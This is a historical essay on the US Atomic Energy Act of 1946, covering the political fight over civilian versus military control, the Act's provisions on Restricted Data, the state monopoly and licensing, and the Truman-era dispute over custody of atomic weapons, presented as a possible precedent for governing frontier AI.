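# Civilian control of atomic energy after 1946 as a precedent for controlling frontier AI

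## Why did the United States put atomic energy under civilians in 1946?

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 transferred the American atomic programme from the Army to a new civilian agency, the United States Atomic Energy Commission. President Harry Truman signed the Act on 1 August 1946, and the Commission took over on 1 January 1947. The law was often called the McMahon Act, after its sponsor, Senator Brien McMahon of Connecticut. The five-member Commission ran the programme until 1975, under the president's direction and the oversight of a joint committee of Congress. Its record is a possible precedent for governing frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, although private companies build and own those models, whereas the government owned atomic technology in 1946.

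### What the Army held at the end of the war

Major General Leslie Groves of the Army Corps of Engineers directed the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. In about three years, and in almost complete secrecy, the project turned laboratory experiments by Enrico Fermi and other physicists into working factories. Plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee enriched uranium, reactors at Hanford in Washington State made plutonium, and a laboratory at Los Alamos in New Mexico designed the weapons. The Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago had done much of the early reactor physics. Industrial firms ran many of the plants under contract, but the Army was in charge of the whole project. When Japan surrendered in August 1945, days after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the Army had the plants, the laboratories, the country's only stock of fissionable material (enriched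 uranium and plutonium, from which bombs are made) and the secrets of how to make more.

Its authority over these things came from the war. No statute settled who should own the plants in peacetime, whether a private company could make plutonium, or what a physicist could publish. Groves had been reluctant to spend money on anything that did not help win the war, so he had built no peacetime organisation. In May 1945 Truman had set up the Interim Committee to oversee atomic matters until Congress created a permanent body. In March 1946 he told reporters that he had put off naming an American representative to the United Nations atomic commission because he hoped Congress would legislate first.

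### The War Department's bill

Two War Department lawyers, Brigadier General Kenneth Royall and William Marbury, drafted the first bill in the summer of 1945. They worked from a 1944 proposal by Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two civilians who had led wartime research. An early draft provided for nine commissioners, four of them military. Representative Andrew May of Kentucky and Senator Edwin Johnson of Colorado introduced the bill on 3 October 1945, the day Truman sent Congress a message asking it to act quickly.

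In the House debate of 17 July 1946, May said that the War Department had written the May-Johnson bill, and that it was no more a May bill or a Johnson bill than a Jones bill (Congressional Record, 1946). He said General Royall had spent two weeks in the committee room helping to revise it, and added, "We thought we had done what the armed forces wanted".

The May–Johnson bill placed a part-time commission in charge of atomic energy. Its drafters wanted experts to run the field with as little political interference as possible, so the commissioners would serve indefinite terms and the president would have only limited power to remove them. A full-time administrator and a deputy would have daily control, and the bill expressly allowed both to be members of the armed forces. It also required the administrator to keep the deputy fully informed, which critics took as a sign that the Army meant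 to fill one post and the Navy the other. The commission would write its own security rules, and violations would carry heavy penalties. *December 1945* (Garisto, 2021) gives the maximum prison sentence as ten years. Other accounts give five years, and they put the largest fine at anything from $10,000 to $100,000.

The bill was only partly military. When Robert Patterson, then under secretary of war, presented it to May's committee, he stressed that the Interim Committee had prepared it. That committee's members were all civilians: Secretary of War Henry Stimson; his alternate, the insurance executive George Harrison; James Byrnes, then a private citizen; an under secretary of the Navy; an assistant secretary of state; and the scientists Bush, Conant and Karl Compton. Groves attended as an adviser. The bill also put a commission above the Army, but opponents worried that nine eminent people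 meeting occasionally would be unable to control a full-time military administrator.

### The scientists' campaign

May's committee heard witnesses on a single day, 9 October. Groves, Bush and Conant testified that the commission needed sweeping powers and that only government control could prevent the misuse of atomic energy, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Isaiah Bowman of Johns Hopkins University told the committee that only the military phase of the war had ended and that the country still had to be prepared. Bush similarly argued that the United States had to stay strong because every nation would try to catch up with it in so powerful a field.

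Scientists disagreed among themselves about the bill. Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Robert Oppenheimer, three of the project's most senior physicists, found it acceptable, though with some misgivings. Most of the resistance came from the laboratories at Chicago and Oak Ridge. Researchers there had put up with military control during the war but saw no reason to accept it in peacetime, when they expected to talk freely to one another again. According to TIME magazine, they thought the bill reflected the Army's view of the atom as primarily a weapon.

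The physicists Leo Szilard and Edward Condon and the chemist Harold Urey attacked the one-day hearing, and Szilard and others went to Washington to meet members of Congress. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the scientists then founded the Federation of Atomic Scientists, which had a small office and one secretary, and found allies in the League of Women Voters, the Farm Bureau, the General Federation of Women's Clubs and the Congress of Industrial Organizations (CIO), a large union federation. TIME's *THE ATOMIC AGE* reported that a few of the scientists talked in private of deliberately breaking the Army's security regulations to force a showdown.

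May gave way and added a second day of hearings on 18 October. Szilard and Herbert Anderson, a physicist from the Chicago laboratory, testified that the bill was so strict that it would keep young scientists out of the field. Szilard also brought a petition from the Chicago and Oak Ridge groups, which objected that the proposed commission and its administrator would answer neither to the president nor to any other authority. They would be "virtually immune from outside criticism or review", because their own security rules could hide whatever a critic might want to examine. In hindsight, this was the more far-reaching complaint, because it would apply even to a commission made up entirely of civilians.

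May's committee reworked the bill under this pressure and reported it to the House in November. Eight months later, May said, it was still on the House calendar.

### Truman changes sides

In the Senate, Arthur Vandenberg, a Michigan Republican, had held the bill up from the start. He wanted a joint committee of both houses to study the question, but failed to get one. McMahon, a freshman senator, then persuaded the Senate to create a special committee and became its chairman. This took atomic energy away from the Senate's Military Affairs Committee, but the eleven members listed by the American Institute of Physics (AIP) still included Vandenberg and Edwin Johnson, the May–Johnson bill's Senate sponsor. According to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center, the committee met almost daily for five months. Its members spent part of November and December learning physics from the scientists.

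Truman had meanwhile begun to doubt the bill he had recommended. John Snyder, who directed the Office of War Mobilization and Reconversion, gave him an analysis of its faults, including its neglect of research into peaceful uses. As the bill lost support in late 1945, Truman stopped backing it.

McMahon introduced his alternative on 20 December 1945. It cut the commission to five full-time members and included no exemption allowing serving officers to sit on it. It also gave wide freedom to publish scientific work, and most of the scientists backed it.

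Truman endorsed and expanded on these principles in his *Letter to Senator McMahon Concerning a Bill for Domestic Development and Control* (1946). He wanted the commission to consist only of civilians, though former officers could serve, and he preferred three members to five. He thought the government should be the only owner and producer of fissionable material. He conceded that a state monopoly had disadvantages, but thought them small compared with the danger of letting anyone else own or make substances on which the nation's safety depended. Private firms could develop devices that used atomic energy, with compulsory licensing of patents, and controls on information should not stifle science.

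By February 1946, both bills called for government control of atomic energy, and nobody with influence was proposing a free market in plutonium. The remaining dispute was over which officials should exercise that control and how much they could keep secret.

### The Army's case

According to Atomic Archive, Groves opposed the McMahon bill for several reasons. He thought its security provisions were weak and that it gave the military too small a role. He disliked full-time commissioners because he believed more eminent people would agree to serve part-time. His opponents had concluded that eminent part-timers would leave the real decisions to the staff. He also objected to giving civilians custody, or physical possession, of the weapons.

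This last point is the closest anyone in the recorded debate came to arguing that a weapon belongs with those who must use it. Groves's reasoning, which has to be partly reconstructed, was that the armed forces would have to deliver an atomic bomb in war, perhaps at very short notice. If another agency held the bombs, the forces would depend on it to maintain them and hand them over in time, and would have less chance to learn how to handle them. No other American weapon was held under such an arrangement. The argument is strong as a point about military readiness, and it was raised again as soon as the Commission began work. But the May–Johnson bill had covered all atomic energy, and the argument is much weaker as a case for Army control of reactors, medical isotopes or university physics.

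McMahon's side answered that atomic energy was more than a weapon and that the country had long distrusted standing armies. At a news conference on 14 March 1946, Truman said that the military had an important part to play and that the government should consult it, but he called it a mistake to think that "only the military can guard the national security" (Truman Library, 1946).

### The spy scandal and the Vandenberg compromise

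By then the mood in Congress had changed. On 16 February 1946 news broke that Igor Gouzenko, a clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, had defected, and that Canadian authorities had arrested 22 people. McMahon called a closed session of his committee with J. Edgar Hoover of the Federal Bureau of Investigation, Secretary of State Byrnes and Groves. Groves told the senators that Alan Nunn May, a British physicist, had passed information about the Manhattan Project to Soviet agents.

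By itself, the leak was a poor argument for Army control, since it had happened while the Army was running the project, but it was a very effective argument for secrecy. The senators rewrote the bill's section on information and changed its title from "Dissemination of Information" to "Control of Information". Scientists kept insisting that the basic physics was no secret and that other countries would work out the rest, but the senators did not believe them. According to TIME's *THE CONGRESS*, the committee agreed that the United States should keep the secret and argued only about whether civilians or soldiers should guard it.

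Vandenberg proposed a settlement that kept the commission civilian but added a Military Liaison Committee, through which the armed forces would advise the commissioners and could appeal disagreements to higher authority. According to Morrow (1946), writing in a partisan socialist weekly, the special committee approved such a board by ten votes to one, with McMahon opposed. The plan caused an uproar. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, spoke of "military fascism", and the CIO strongly opposed military control. Truman was more restrained. Asked at the same March news conference whether the Vandenberg amendment met his concerns, he said he had not read it and referred the reporters to his letter.

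The compromise held and probably saved the bill, because senators who feared for national security could vote for a civilian commission once the armed forces had a formal way to be heard. The Senate passed the bill by voice vote on 1 June 1946, after a debate that lasted little more than two hours, according to TIME.

### The House, the conference and the handover

The House was much less friendly to the bill, which went there to May's Military Affairs Committee. When it reached the floor on 17 July, May spent part of his opening speech denying that he had obstructed it. Representative Clare Boothe Luce asked for more time to debate, saying that members who had studied the matter for six months were still confused. Helen Gahagan Douglas of California, the bill's sponsor in the House, defended the sharing of scientific knowledge, arguing that the American lead in weapons could only be temporary,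 whereas open research could preserve the country's lead in science. But the House voted 99 to 94 on 19 July to strike out a provision for sharing information on industrial uses with other nations, according to the Evening Star's newspaper report *INDUSTRIAL USES* (1946).

The next day the House passed the bill by 265 votes to 79. The House version reserved a seat on the commission for a military representative, so the vote is weaker evidence of support for civilian control than histories often suggest. The Senate refused to accept the military seat. Vandenberg, who had given the armed forces their advisory board, led the senators opposed to giving them a vote on the commission, and the House backed down in conference, TIME reported. Both houses agreed to the final text on 26 July.

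Truman signed it six days later. Congress admitted in the first section of the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946) that the effect of atomic energy on civilian life "cannot now be determined". The statement of purpose listed public welfare, free competition and world peace, and made them all subject to the common defence and security. At midnight on 1 January 1947 the Commission took over the plants and laboratories from the Army.

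The scientists had won civilian control, the issue they had taken to the public, but had lost much of the argument over secrecy. Wendell Furry, a Harvard physicist who had represented the Association of Cambridge Scientists in Washington, told The Harvard Crimson that the result was "terrible but not as bad as it might have been".

### Three meanings of civilian control

Truman complained in March 1946 that neither the public nor Congress clearly understood what civilian control meant. Even people on the winning side used the phrase to mean at least three things, and a government can have one of them without the others.

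**Control by people outside the armed forces** is the plain meaning of "civilian control", and the one McMahon fought for. The Act established it formally by keeping military officers off the Commission. In practice, it depended on whether the civilians kept control of the weapons and the decisions when the armed services pressed for them.

**Limits on the president.** Truman wanted no limits on the president's control of atomic energy. He asked for a civilian group "directly responsible to the President", and pointed out that the president was also commander in chief. The bill that Congress rejected was stricter in one respect, because its commissioners would have been hard for a president to dismiss. The Act also has no rule on who may order the use of a bomb, as *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, from the history site The President and the Bomb, makes clear. Transferring control from generals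 to civilians could therefore leave one civilian, the president, with more power than before. Whether he was limited in practice depends on whether anyone could refuse him or slow him down.

The petition from Chicago and Oak Ridge had raised the issue of public accountability in October 1945. Putting civilians on the Commission did not resolve it, because civilians who classify their own records can avoid scrutiny as easily as military officers can. Congress set up a joint committee of its own to watch the Commission, but in the same Act it tightened the secrecy around the Commission's work. The Commission was accountable to the public only if people outside the programme, including those living near its plants and test sites, could find out what it was doing and get it changed.

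## What powers did the 1946 Act create, and who held them?

Most of the 21 sections of the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 give powers to the Commission, which received the plants, the materials, the weapons and control over atomic information. Congress reserved several decisions for the president, including the most important ones about weapons, and gave the armed forces a right to be consulted and to appeal. *Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and Amendments* (Udell, 1976) reprints the law with later changes, the earliest from 1948. Congress had expected to make changes. In section 1, it described atomic energy as a field with "unknown factors" and treated any law on it as open to revision.

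### The commissioners and their staff

Under section 2(a), the president chose the five commissioners and the Senate had to confirm them. He had to set out each nominee's experience and qualifications. He also picked the chairman, who earned $17,500 a year while the others earned $15,000, but the Act gave the chairman no other advantage. Three commissioners made a quorum. Congress barred commissioners from holding other jobs, which ruled out the eminent part-timers whom Groves preferred.

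The first commissioners' terms were all due to end in August 1948. After that, each commissioner would serve five years, with one term expiring every year. A new president who waited for terms to expire would need about two and a half years to replace a majority. According to Udell, an amendment of 3 July 1948 delayed this schedule by extending the first commissioners' terms to the end of June 1950, when the staggered terms would begin.

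The Act lists three grounds on which the president could remove a commissioner: "inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance in office". Disagreement over policy is not among them. The Act names particular decisions that the president had to make or approve, but it has no general clause placing the Commission under his orders. This was less formal control than Truman had requested. But Hewlett and Duncan (1972) concluded in *Atomic Shield*, the Commission's official history for 1947 to 1952, that by 1952 the Commission was no longer unique among agencies in its independence and was becoming an integral part of the executive branch.

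A general manager handled administration and had only the functions the Commission gave him, so he was much weaker in law than the full-time administrator in the May–Johnson bill. But the president appointed him with the Senate's consent, and the Commission could only recommend whom to appoint or remove, so the commissioners could not dismiss their own chief executive. Congress corrected this in September 1950 by letting the Commission appoint the general manager and remove him at will.

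Section 2 also created divisions of research, production, engineering and military application. The Commission appointed the four directors and decided which of its powers each division would exercise. The director of the Division of Military Application had to be a member of the armed forces. Section 2(d) let an officer keep his commission while in the post, and topped up his service pay to the director's salary of $14,000. The officer managing the civilian agency's weapons work therefore legally worked for the commissioners, but could return to his military career.

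The General Advisory Committee, a panel of nine civilians, advised the Commission on scientific and technical questions. The president appointed its members for six-year terms without needing the Senate's consent. They elected their own chairman and had to meet at least four times a year. They earned $50 for each day of meetings, so Congress evidently expected them to have other work. Their legal position was weak because the Act did not require the Commission to consult them, keep them informed or explain itself when it ignored their advice, and it gave them nobody to appeal to.

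### How the armed forces could object

The Military Liaison Committee had all of these things. The U.S. Congress set out its procedure in section 2(c):

1. The secretaries of war and the navy assigned as many representatives to the committee as they chose.
2. The Commission had to consult the committee on every atomic matter that the committee itself considered military. The Act's examples include how bombs were developed, made, stored and used, how much fissionable material went to military research, and who could have information about weapons.
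3. The Commission had to keep the committee "fully informed" of these matters. In return, the committee had to keep the Commission fully informed of all atomic work in the two departments.
4. The committee could send the Commission written recommendations whenever it liked.
5. If the committee concluded that something the Commission had done, planned to do or failed to do was adverse to the departments' responsibilities, it could take the matter to the two secretaries.
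6. If either secretary agreed, he could refer the dispute to the president, whose decision was final.

The committee's greatest advantage was its power to decide what counted as military, so the Commission could not withhold a matter by calling it civilian. This power gave the committee a very wide reach at first because, as Hewlett and Duncan describe, the atomic establishment of 1947 was little more than the remains of the organisation that had made the first bombs.

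But the committee could not vote on the Commission's decisions or veto them. The Act did not require the Commission to stop work during an appeal, and an objection could reach the president by this route only if a department head agreed to take it there. The Commission had no equivalent procedure for complaining about the Army or Navy, although its members could presumably go to the president themselves.

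In October 1949 Congress adapted the section to the new Department of Defense. The amendment, as given in Udell, added the Air Force and had the president appoint a chairman, who could be a serving officer, with the Senate's consent. Under the original text, either the secretary of war or the secretary of the navy could take a complaint to the president even if the other disagreed. The amendment sent appeals to the secretary of defense alone, so one official could now stop a complaint from reaching the president.

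### The government monopoly

Section 9 required the president to order the transfer to the Commission of all the government's fissionable material, atomic weapons, weapon parts, plants, patents, contracts and technical information. This covered everything the Manhattan Project had left behind, while Sections 4 and 5 dealt with anything made later.

Section 4 made it unlawful for any "person" to own a plant for producing fissionable material, or to produce the material, except as the Act allowed. The main exception was for research facilities that, in the Commission's opinion, were too small to make enough material for a bomb within a reasonable time. Section 18 defines "person" unusually broadly, including the United States and its agencies and leaving out only the Commission and its staff, so the ban applied to the Army as well as to chemical companies.

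Private companies could operate the plants under contract, as they had during the war. Contractors needed permission to subcontract any of the work, and they had to submit reports, accept frequent inspections and follow the Commission's safety and security rules. At least once a year, the president decided how much fissionable material the plants would make, which set an upper limit on the number of bombs.

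Section 5 gave the Commission ownership of all fissionable material in the country, including any produced later. A laboratory could keep some with the Commission's permission but could not own it. The definition covered plutonium, uranium enriched in the isotope 235, and any other material that the Commission found could release substantial energy through a chain reaction, so the Commission could extend its monopoly through its own findings. The section also banned unauthorised possession, all private imports and exports, and taking any part in producing the material abroad. The maximum penalty for wilfully breaking these bans was five years in prison, or death if the offender intended to injure the United States and the jury recommended it.

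Congress wanted research to continue under the monopoly, so it directed the Commission to distribute enough material for "widespread independent research", as far as practicable, provided that nobody received enough to build a bomb. Radioactive by-products, such as isotopes for medicine, were easier to obtain, with priority for researchers and doctors. The Commission had to take material back from anyone who failed to follow its safety standards.

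The rules for raw uranium and thorium were looser. Private companies could mine the ore, but they needed a licence to transfer it after mining it, unless the quantity was unimportant. The Commission could guarantee prices to encourage mining and requisition supplies. Congress reserved any deposits on public land for the United States, subject to existing claims.

### Patents and compensation

Section 11 revoked existing patents on inventions useful only for producing fissionable material or for atomic weapons, and barred new ones. If an invention also had ordinary uses, the patent remained valid for those, but its owner could not enforce it against weapons work, the production of fissionable material or atomic research. Anyone who made an invention useful for weapons or for producing fissionable material generally had to report it to the Commission within 60 days, unless a patent application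 already described it.

The U.S. Congress chose compulsory licensing for patents on peaceful uses of atomic energy, as Truman had proposed. The Commission had to declare a patent "affected with the public interest" if the invention was essential to using atomic energy and licensing it would serve the Act's purposes. The Commission and its licensees could then use the invention for a reasonable royalty. A court could order them to pay the royalty but could not bar them from using the invention.

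The government had to pay "just compensation" for the property and patent rights it took, and the Commission, which benefited from the taking, set the amount. An owner who thought the offer too low received half of it immediately and could sue for the rest. Inventors unhappy with a royalty or an award could appeal within 30 days to the Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia, which had to accept the Commission's findings of fact if substantial evidence supported them.

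### Licences for private use

Section 7 required a licence for almost any use of atomic energy outside research and medicine. Once the Commission thought a commercial use had practical value, it had to report to the president on the likely social, political, economic and international effects. The president then sent the report to Congress with his recommendations. The Commission could not issue licences for that use until Congress had been in session for 90 days, not counting adjournments of more than three days. If Congress did nothing in that time, licensing could begin.

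Each licence ran for a fixed period, and the Commission could revoke it at any time. Licensees had to meet safety standards and share technical information that would help others enter the field. If a licence might encourage a monopoly, the Commission had to refuse it or attach conditions, in consultation with the attorney general. It also had to refuse any licence it believed would harm national defence.

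One sentence in section 7(a) largely prevented these rules from creating a regulated private industry. It barred licences for any activity that produced fissionable material along the way, with exceptions for research and for the Commission's own plants. A uranium reactor makes plutonium as it runs, so a private company could not build an ordinary nuclear power station. It could only buy surplus energy from the Commission's plants, which section 7(d) allowed the Commission to sell to utilities. U.S. Congress' *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* (1954) opened the field to private firms but kept the Commission, the general manager and both committees.

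### Weapons

Section 6(a) authorised the Commission to do military research and to make atomic bombs, bomb parts and other weapons, but only with the president's "express consent and direction". The Commission needed that consent at least once a year, so its legal authority to make bombs would lapse if a president did nothing.

The section also allowed the president to direct the Commission to supply the armed forces with weapons or fissionable material "for such use as he deems necessary in the interest of national defense", and to let them make or acquire atomic weapons themselves. Section 6(b) made it a crime for anyone, including the armed forces, to make, transfer or acquire an atomic weapon without the Commission's authorisation.

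The Act gave civilians custody of atomic weapons but let the president transfer them to the armed forces. Section 6 set no limit on how many he could transfer, required neither an emergency nor the consent of Congress, and gave the Commission no ground for refusing. Civilians therefore kept custody only as long as successive presidents wanted them to.

The Act gives no one the authority to order a nuclear attack or the right to be consulted before one, although the word "use" appears in the delivery clause and in the list of subjects on which the Commission had to consult the armed forces. According to The President and the Bomb, people often cite the Act as the only formal statutory basis for the president's authority to launch nuclear weapons, but the passage they rely on concerns custody. The authority to order their use therefore had to come from elsewhere, presumably the president's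 constitutional position as commander in chief. Congress did not fill this gap when it revised the law in 1954, and it left the rules on manufacture and custody largely unchanged. The U.S. Code (2009), the official compilation of federal law, still refers readers from the old section 6 to two current sections.

### Restricted Data

Section 10 created a new kind of official secret called Restricted Data. It covered "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons", as well as all data on making fissionable material or using it to generate power. The only exception was data that the Commission decided could be published without harming national defence.

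Restricted Data was secret until the Commission released it, whereas information under an ordinary classification system is open until an official marks it secret. The definition did not depend on who produced the information. A physicist who worked out a new way to enrich uranium, using his own equipment and no government papers, would on the plain wording have produced Restricted Data. Lawyers later described such information as "born secret". The definition covered atomic power as well as bombs.

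The penalties depended on the person's state of mind:

- Someone who disclosed Restricted Data intending to injure the United States, or to give a foreign nation an advantage, faced up to 20 years in prison and a fine of $20,000. A court could impose death or life imprisonment only if the person had intended to injure the United States and the jury recommended it.
- Someone who disclosed it with reason to believe that it would be used in either way faced up to ten years and a fine of $10,000.
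- The heavier penalties also applied to anyone who, with the same intent, acquired Restricted Data or who stole, altered or destroyed records used in atomic work.

These offences are narrower than the definition. A scientist who published Restricted Data in good faith, with no reason to expect harm, did not clearly commit any of them. The Act's general penalty clause does not cover this part of section 10. Other secrecy laws still applied, and section 16(c) let the Commission ask a court to stop anyone who was about to violate the Act. Only the attorney general could order a prosecution under section 10, after advising the Commission.

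The Act also required the Commission's contractors and licensees, and the researchers it supported, to promise in writing not to give anyone access to Restricted Data until the Federal Bureau of Investigation had investigated the person's "character, associations, and loyalty" and the Commission had cleared them. People who already had access under the Manhattan Project could keep it while they were being checked.

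Section 10 also directed the Commission to encourage the spread of scientific information, because science needs free criticism, but only as far as defence and security allowed. The Commission decided how much could be shared, so it still chose which of its own secrets outsiders could read, much as the Chicago and Oak Ridge petitioners had feared under the earlier bill.

### What Congress kept for itself

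Section 15 created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine senators and nine representatives. No party could have more than five of the nine members from either house. The Commission had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed" of its activities. The word "currently" mattered because Congress could otherwise have learned of decisions months later, from the reports that section 17 required every January and July.

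The Joint Committee could summon witnesses and documents, hire its own experts, and use the staff and information of government departments. Every bill that mainly concerned atomic energy had to go through it. It could not veto decisions by the Commission or the president, so its influence depended on what it knew and what it could persuade Congress to pass. Only the Commission had to keep the committee informed. The War and Navy Departments had to report their atomic work to the Commission, through the Military Liaison Committee, but not to Congress.

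Two other clauses affected how much outsiders could check. Section 14 applied the ordinary rules on judicial review of federal agencies to the Commission from the start, so people harmed by its decisions could go to court. But Section 19 allowed Congress to give the Commission some money that it could account for just by certifying the spending.

Congress could change any of these arrangements by passing a new law. The table shows who else could overrule each holder under the original 1946 text.

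| Power | Section | Holder | Who could overrule the holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointing commissioners | 2(a) | President | Senate, by refusing consent |
| Removing a commissioner | 2(a) | President, on three grounds | Nobody named in the Act |
| Daily administration | 2(a) | General manager | Commission |
| Scientific advice | 2(b) | General Advisory Committee | Commission, by ignoring the advice |
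| Objecting on military matters | 2(c) | Military Liaison Committee | Both secretaries, by declining to take up the objection; otherwise the president |
| Setting the yearly output of fissionable material | 4(c) | President | Nobody named in the Act |
| Owning and distributing fissionable material | 4 and 5 | Commission | President, by ordering delivery to the armed forces or deciding a military appeal |
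| Making weapons | 6(a) | Commission | President, by withholding his yearly consent |
| Transferring weapons to the armed forces | 6(a) | President | Nobody named in the Act |
| Ordering the use of a weapon | None | Not assigned | Not assigned |
| Licensing commercial use | 7 | Commission, after a 90-day wait | Courts, on review |
| Releasing Restricted Data | 10(b) | Commission | President, if the armed forces appealed over weapons information |
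| Prosecuting secrecy offences | 10(b) | Attorney general | Courts, by acquitting |
| Setting compensation | 11 and 13 | Commission | Courts |
| Investigating the Commission | 15 | Joint Committee | Nobody named in the Act |

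## Did the Commission keep the weapons out of military hands?

Truman made little use of his power under the 1946 Act to transfer atomic weapons from the Commission to the armed forces. In mid-1950 the Commission still held every complete weapon in the stockpile, and three years later the armed forces held nine. President Dwight Eisenhower needed no new law to increase the military share, which reached two-thirds by mid-1959 and about 90 per cent by 1961.

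### A stockpile that nobody could use quickly

On 3 April 1947, Truman received a briefing on the stockpile. The written report left the number of bombs blank, and David Lilienthal, the Commission's first chairman, told him it was about 13. None of them was assembled, and the country had no team competent to assemble one. Truman was shocked, according to the Pentagon study *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense [Atomic Energy], 1978). The historian Alex Wellerstein estimates in *The Custody Dispute Over the Bomb* (2012) that an atomic attack on the Soviet Union would have taken at least weeks to launch.

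The Commission's custody of the weapons made little practical difference in that first year, but it made it hard for the armed forces to learn about them. The services had set up the Armed Forces Special Weapons Project, a joint organisation under Groves, to train crews and handle the military side of atomic energy. But even an empty bomb casing counted as Restricted Data, so a soldier needed a full FBI investigation before he could look at one.

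In November 1947 Brigadier General Lewis Brereton, chairman of the Military Liaison Committee, told Lilienthal that the armed forces needed "actual custody of the completed weapons" to be ready to use them. Lilienthal believed only the president could change the arrangement. Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, thought the bombs were too complicated for soldiers to maintain, and in February 1948 the General Advisory Committee agreed that the technical reasons for waiting were valid. This objection was bound to weaken, because the armed forces were training technicians as fast as they could.

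The two sides spent a week together at the New Mexico sites in May 1948. During the visit, the Military Liaison Committee defined custody as accounting for, guarding, inspecting and repairing the weapons, and making them available for training and research. Its new civilian chairman, Donald Carpenter, concluded that the military could already do all of this except the expert study that led to better designs. He asked Major General Kenneth Nichols, Groves's successor, to draft the case for transferring custody to the military.

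Nichols based his case for transferring the weapons to the military on unity of command. He argued that a single chain of authority should run from the president to the units that would fight, and that it had to include control of their weapons. If two organisations controlled one function, somebody might fail to act because of confusion about whose job it was. He also argued that crews needed to know their weapons well enough to trust them. The Commission's practical answer was a plan for handing the weapons over quickly in an emergency, which the two sides had agreed by April. Lilienthal rejected the transfer on 18 June, although he conceded a week later that the Commission could not keep custody of weapons at military bases overseas.

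### The meeting of 21 July 1948

The Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin on 24 June 1948. Within a week Truman ordered B-29 bombers to Britain and West Germany, but the atomic bombs stayed in the United States. James Forrestal, the first secretary of defense, pressed him to reconsider civilian custody of the bombs. Forrestal recorded that Truman said on 15 July that he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" deciding when to drop one. But Truman agreed to hear both sides.

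The hearing took fifteen minutes, according to the times in Lilienthal's notes. Forrestal's diary entry, *Meeting at the White House* (1948), summarizes the arguments. The military wanted custody because it believed that whoever had to deliver the bomb should hold it and be familiar with it, and that authority should lie in one place. Lilienthal objected that the bomb was more than another weapon and had the widest international and diplomatic implications. He also thought that the law creating the Commission dealt with the president's constitutional position, and that the Commission could maintain and improve the weapons more efficiently if it kept custody.

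Lilienthal's own notes, *Meeting with the President* (1948), are much livelier. Truman looked "worn and grim". Lilienthal decided not to read the Commission's letter aloud. Instead he told Truman that the technical points mattered less than broad policy, which the president had thought about harder than any other living man. He said that for the Commission to lecture him on it would be like teaching a grandmother to spin, and Truman chuckled. When Lilienthal mentioned the fight for civilian control, Truman said they were still having to fight for those principles.

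Forrestal appealed to Truman, a former artillery officer, as "an old weaponeer" who would know the importance of getting used to a new weapon. Another speaker on the military side complained that his men could take out bombs only without the "hot stuff". Kenneth Royall, the secretary of the Army, then said that the government was spending 98 per cent of its atomic energy money on weapons, and that this made no sense if it was not going to use them. Lilienthal thought these remarks could hardly have reassured a president who was wondering whether to trust the military with the bomb.

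Lilienthal was not a neutral source on his own success. But Royall's remark was an odd one to make to Truman, because nearly three years after Hiroshima he had still not decided when the United States would use the bomb. An account published by CrimeReads suggests that Truman avoided the question because he did not want anyone to use atomic bombs again. Forrestal's entry supports the view that the bomb's use concerned him most. Truman told the 21 July meeting that responsibility for using the bomb was his and that he intended to keep it.

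Truman announced his decision on 24 July, calling custody of atomic weapons, like the rest of the programme, "the proper function of the civil authorities". His formal reply to Forrestal cited public policy, the close connection between custody and weapons research, the efficiency of the existing arrangements and the world situation. In private, according to Forrestal, he also mentioned the coming election and said he might reconsider afterwards. He won the election and did not change his mind. In April 1949 Senator Millard Tydings urged him to put the military in charge, and Truman told the General Advisory Committee that the question would stay decided while he was president.

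### Splitting the bomb in two

The armed forces still gained some control over the bombs, because bombs of the time had two separable parts. The larger was a heavy assembly of conventional explosives, detonators, fuses and casing. The smaller was the nuclear core, a capsule of fissionable material that someone had to insert before use. The assembly could not produce a nuclear explosion without its capsule, so the Commission could lock up the capsules and let the armed forces practise with the assemblies, store them near their aircraft or send them abroad. Later designs such as the Mark 5 let the crew insert the capsule in flight, which made it more practical to keep the two parts separate until shortly before use.

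The separation also made up for how few civilians guarded the stockpile. At the Baker storage site, the Commission had 11 people and the armed forces had about 500, including two assembly teams of 77 men and some 200 guards. The other sites worked in much the same way from June 1949. Soldiers inspected and maintained the weapons under Commission supervision, and the Commission had neither the staff nor a plan to replace them.

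By 1950 the military clearly had the skill to look after bombs, and the Commission itself proposed giving up the non-nuclear parts. On 14 June Truman approved the permanent transfer of 90 non-nuclear assemblies for training. After the Korean War began eleven days later, he let the armed forces station more assemblies at bases overseas. By the end of July, 89 were in Britain, and others went to Guam and to an aircraft carrier. The nuclear capsules for these assemblies stayed with the Commission in the United States, ready for fast aircraft to take them abroad if Truman gave the order.

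In April 1951 Truman went further and transferred nine complete weapons. Gordon Dean, who had succeeded Lilienthal as chairman, telephoned the White House after hearing that the Joint Chiefs of Staff had asked for them. Truman had already decided by the time he saw Dean on the afternoon of 6 April. Dean came away believing that the Commission and the State Department would at least have a say before anyone used the weapons. Truman named General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, as his personal representative for custody, and the weapons reached Guam in late June.

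By then the commissioners were less resistant. According to the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense, at least one of them called Commission custody "an empty concept". The Commission and the Military Liaison Committee jointly proposed sending enough capsules overseas to match all the assemblies already there. But the Joint Chiefs rejected the proposal as untimely, without explaining why.

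The Joint Chiefs reopened the question of custody in December 1951, which led to a set of "agreed concepts" that Truman approved on 10 September 1952. Under these, the Department of Defense would have custody of all atomic weapons outside the continental United States, and of as many inside it as "operational flexibility and military readiness" required. The Commission would keep the rest. There was no upper limit on the number of weapons the military could hold inside the country, so it could in principle claim almost the whole stockpile as needed for readiness.

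The Commission did win clearer limits on military authority in the drafting. *Agreed Concepts Regarding Atomic Weapons* (Wellerstein and Kelly, 2018) explains that the Commission had objected strongly to earlier wording that was vague about how, when and where the military could use the weapons. The final text made clear that possessing a weapon gave the Department of Defense no authority to use it. This separated custody from use authority on paper, and made it easier for a president to give up custody while keeping the authority to order use.

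Defense officials soon drafted an executive order that would have given them the entire stockpile. They dropped it after consulting the State Department and the Commission. When Truman left office in January 1953, the armed forces still had only the nine complete weapons.

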